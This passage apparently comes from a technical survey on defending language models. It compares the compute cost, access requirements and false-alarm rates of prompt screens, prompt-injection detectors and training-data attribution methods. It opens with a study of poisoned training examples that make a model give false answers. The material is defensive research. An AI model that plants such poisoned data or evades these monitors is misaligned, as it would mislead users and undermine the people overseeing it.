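These two methods found the same share of altered examples, but removing their top-ranked examples had very different effects. Jiao and colleagues deleted the top ten examples for each altered name and retrained the model. It still gave the false answer 20% of the time after filtering with RepSim, but only 1% after filtering with gradient similarity. On the smallest model they tested, the rates were almost the same, at 13.3% and 12.7%.

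## Cost, access and error rates compared

The reported running times for GradSafe, CausalArmor, TrackStar and the other systems come from different models and processors, so they are hard to compare. Counting arithmetic operations puts the methods on one scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so the two total about 6N.

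JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* splits the backward pass into two equal parts. One computes gradients with respect to each layer's input, which the layers below need, and the other computes gradients for the parameters. GradSafe needs both parts, but Token Highlighter needs only gradients for the prompt's tokens, so in principle it could skip the parameter gradients and use about 4N.

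The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these add a fraction n/(12d) to the computation in a forward pass, where n is the length of the prompt in tokens and d is the length of an activation vector. If d is 4,096, they add about 1% for a 500-token prompt but double the computation at about 49,000 tokens.

### Screening a 500-token prompt

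The figures in the table are illustrations for a model with 7 billion parameters, not measurements. Each method's operations are in addition to those for processing the prompt.

| Task | Operations | Relative to reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 7 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 4 × 10⁶ | Less than a millionth |
| Gradients for the prompt's tokens | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2 |
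| Gradients for all parameters | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 3 |
| Leave-one-out on ten passages | 7 × 10¹³ | 10 |

The last row assumes that the prompt consists of ten passages of 50 tokens. Leave-one-out then takes one pass over the full prompt and ten passes over 450 tokens, each with a different passage removed, or 5,000 tokens in all. Serving software can reduce this to 2,750 tokens by reusing its work on the text before each removed passage, which the removal doesn't affect.

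Operation counts are only a rough guide to time. *Grad Detect* (2026), which uses gradients to detect false statements by a model, reports 45 milliseconds for a forward pass on a 3-billion-parameter model and 38 for the backward pass. The backward pass should have taken 90 milliseconds under the rule, twice as long as the forward pass. When the input is short, processors probably spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory, which the rule doesn't count.

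The delay also matters less if the model writes a long reply. *GRADE* (2026) reports that a backward pass on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds 0.063 seconds, or 2.2%. That implies a total of almost three seconds per reasoning step, which probably includes the time spent writing the step.

### Gradients for a trillion training tokens

Tracing an answer with gradients requires the same 6N operations for every training token. For the 7-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the total is 4.2 × 10²² operations, as many as one pass of training over the same data.

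If a developer did all this for a single query, tracing one answer would take six billion times as many operations as reading the prompt. Storing the gradients and reusing them for a million queries lowers each query's share to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, still 6,000 times as many as reading the prompt. A screen has to run on every request, so after two billion prompts of 500 tokens, a gradient screen would have used as much computation as building the store.

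Suppose the trillion tokens come from a billion documents, and the developer compresses each document's gradient to 4,096 two-byte numbers. The stored gradients would take up about 8.2 terabytes. Comparing a new query with every document would take about 8 × 10¹² operations, only slightly more than processing the prompt. Moving 8.2 terabytes from disk to the processor is likely to take longer than the arithmetic, so answering many queries in one scan helps.

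A developer could also compute the gradients on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this on image classifiers by using attribution scores from small networks to predict the behaviour of a large one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller, though the score was already low and had little room to fall.

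The evidence for language models is more mixed. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and found that the losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times more computation to train. But these datasets differed from each other far more than two training sets that differ by one document. When they used small models to select training data for the large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model took four times less computation than the large one. SafeTulu's gradients came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and still improved the safety of an 8-billion-parameter one, so a small model can be good enough for coarse filtering.

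### What serving software keeps

Companies serve models with software that discards intermediate results as soon as possible, because memory limits how many requests a processor can handle at once. This affects attention weights most. For an 8,000-token prompt, each attention head's full table of weights has 64 million entries. Storing the tables for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3 8B in two-byte numbers would take 131 gigabytes.

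The algorithm in *FlashAttention* (2022) computes attention in blocks small enough for the processor's fast on-chip memory. It uses each block's weights immediately and never writes them to main memory. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that code of this kind is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Attention Tracker and AttnTrace therefore can't simply read the weights from an ordinary server, even though the model computes them.

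An IBM plug-in for vLLM works around this for Attention Tracker. It saves the vectors from which the chosen heads compute their attention weights, then recomputes only the weights it needs (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports a demonstration with an 8-billion-parameter model in which detection raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1%.

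Recomputing all the weights takes much longer. Blum and colleagues found that it cut the tokens a server could process per second by 20% for 16,000-token prompts. Their own version of the attention code, which keeps only the weights above a threshold, cut them by 5%. Since the weights from one token add up to 1, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01. Keeping only the larger weights should suit AttnTrace, which uses only the highest ones, but it could distort Attention Tracker's score if much of the attention on an instruction consists of many small weights.

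Activations are easier to obtain. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies them from a running server and slows online service by about 6% on average. The tool could reach every internal value on the paper's list except attention weights. vLLM can now save activations too, but only for the tokens of the prompt, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. That would be enough for a probe like Gemini's, which reads prompts, but not for Anthropic's, which also monitors the reply.

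The saved activations also take up a lot of space. Those from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy 268 megabytes for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. A probe that runs inside the server avoids moving this data because it only has to return a score. Blum and colleagues tested nine applications, which slowed the server by 1.8% on average, and found that a single-layer probe was among those that slowed it least.

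Gradients are the least convenient to obtain because a backward pass needs the activations from every layer of the forward pass, while a server normally keeps only what it needs to generate further tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *GRADE* needed 17% more memory for the backward pass. PyTorch's *Gradient Modes* describes a setting that runs finished models faster by turning off the tracking needed to compute gradients. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* explains that even when developers use vLLM during training, the server only generates text and a separate program does the backward pass.

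Ko and Chen list gradients among the things vLLM can't provide or provides inefficiently. Their project's applications include a version of Token Highlighter, so workarounds exist. A company could also run GradSafe on a second copy of the model outside the server, but a 7-billion-parameter model would take another 14 gigabytes of memory.

### Who can run each method

| Method | What it needs | Who can run it |
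|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | The agent's tool calls | Any company that runs an agent |
| CausalArmor | The agent's context and an open model as a proxy | Any company that runs an agent |
| Probes, Attention Tracker | Activations or attention weights | Whoever hosts the model |
| GradSafe, Token Highlighter | Parameters and a backward pass | Whoever has the parameters |
| OLMoTrace | The answer and the training text | The developer, or anyone if the text is public |
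| Influence functions, TrackStar, LoRIF | Parameters and the training text | The developer, or anyone if both are public |

A customer of a closed model can still use some of the methods that need access to a model's parameters. GradSafe scores only the prompt, so the customer could run it on an open model and pass the approved prompts to the closed one. The score would then reflect what the open model has learned to refuse. For prompt injections, *DriftNet* (2026) reads only the log of an agent's actions, so it works with any model that leaves one.

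Tracing requires the training data, and there is no similar substitute for it. A report based on research from June 2024, *training data attribution examining its adoption and use*, identifies this as the main limit on public access. Developers have reasons to keep their data private, including competition, privacy and lawsuits over how they collected it. The report suggests developers could run the tracing themselves and return the names of sources without the texts.

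*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies attribution by outsiders who have the training data but not the model. The outsider trains a substitute model on the data and uses it to compute attribution scores. The table gives the LDS of these scores, measured on the real model.

| Real model | Substitute | Size relative to the real model | LDS |
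|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2 | 3% | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 100% | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.054 |

For the substitute model, a similar design mattered more than size. Training it to imitate the real model's outputs barely helped, probably because two models can give similar answers and still have different gradients. An outsider can safely guess that a commercial chatbot is a transformer, but the text experiments used only GPT-2 variants, so they don't show how much the remaining differences between transformers matter. Scores were low even when the substitute had the same design as GPT-2.

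Someone with a published model and its data may still lack the saved copies from training that TracIn uses, or the repeatable training run that MAGIC requires. For such cases, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each example if training continues. In its experiments, simple gradient methods sometimes predicted this sensitivity well, but their accuracy fell as the extra training went on. Influence functions were more stable but, surprisingly, less accurate.

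### False alarms in screening

Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, a screen that catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 1% raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A second screen that catches the same share but has a false positive rate of 0.05% raises about 500 false alarms, roughly a third of its total. If a reviewer spends a minute on each alarm, the first screen creates 182 hours of work and the second creates 24.

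The comparison assumes that the second screen still catches 95% of harmful requests, but raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms also makes it miss more harmful requests. A cascade like the ones for Gemini and Claude can help. If a probe with a false positive rate of 5% sends the requests it flags to a second detector with a rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.05%. Each detector would have to catch about 97.5% of the harmful requests for the pair to catch 95%. In practice, the detectors' errors aren't fully independent.

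This arrangement also makes slower methods practical. Leave-one-out on ten passages takes ten times as much computation as reading the prompt, but if the second detector uses it, it runs on only about 5% of requests. Averaged over all requests, that is about half the computation of reading the prompt.

### Wrong leads in tracing

An investigator who traces an answer usually reads the top of a ranked list of documents. If nine of the first ten are irrelevant and each takes a minute to read, the investigator loses nine minutes, but no user gets a refusal because of these errors.

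Ranking training documents has to be far more accurate than screening prompts, because the right document must rank above nearly all of the training set. Suppose one document out of a billion taught the model a false claim, and a method has an AUROC of 0.9999. On average, 100,000 other documents (0.01%) would still rank above the right one, so the investigator would probably never see it. A method that does well with a few hundred candidates, as TRAK did with 300 distractors, can therefore do poorly on a large corpus.

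Errors are more serious when nobody reads the list. SafeTulu's filter automatically removed a fifth of the data, including refusals that probably made the models safer. A wrong attribution could also harm someone if it is used to decide who receives royalties or who is to blame for a fault. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods failed to.
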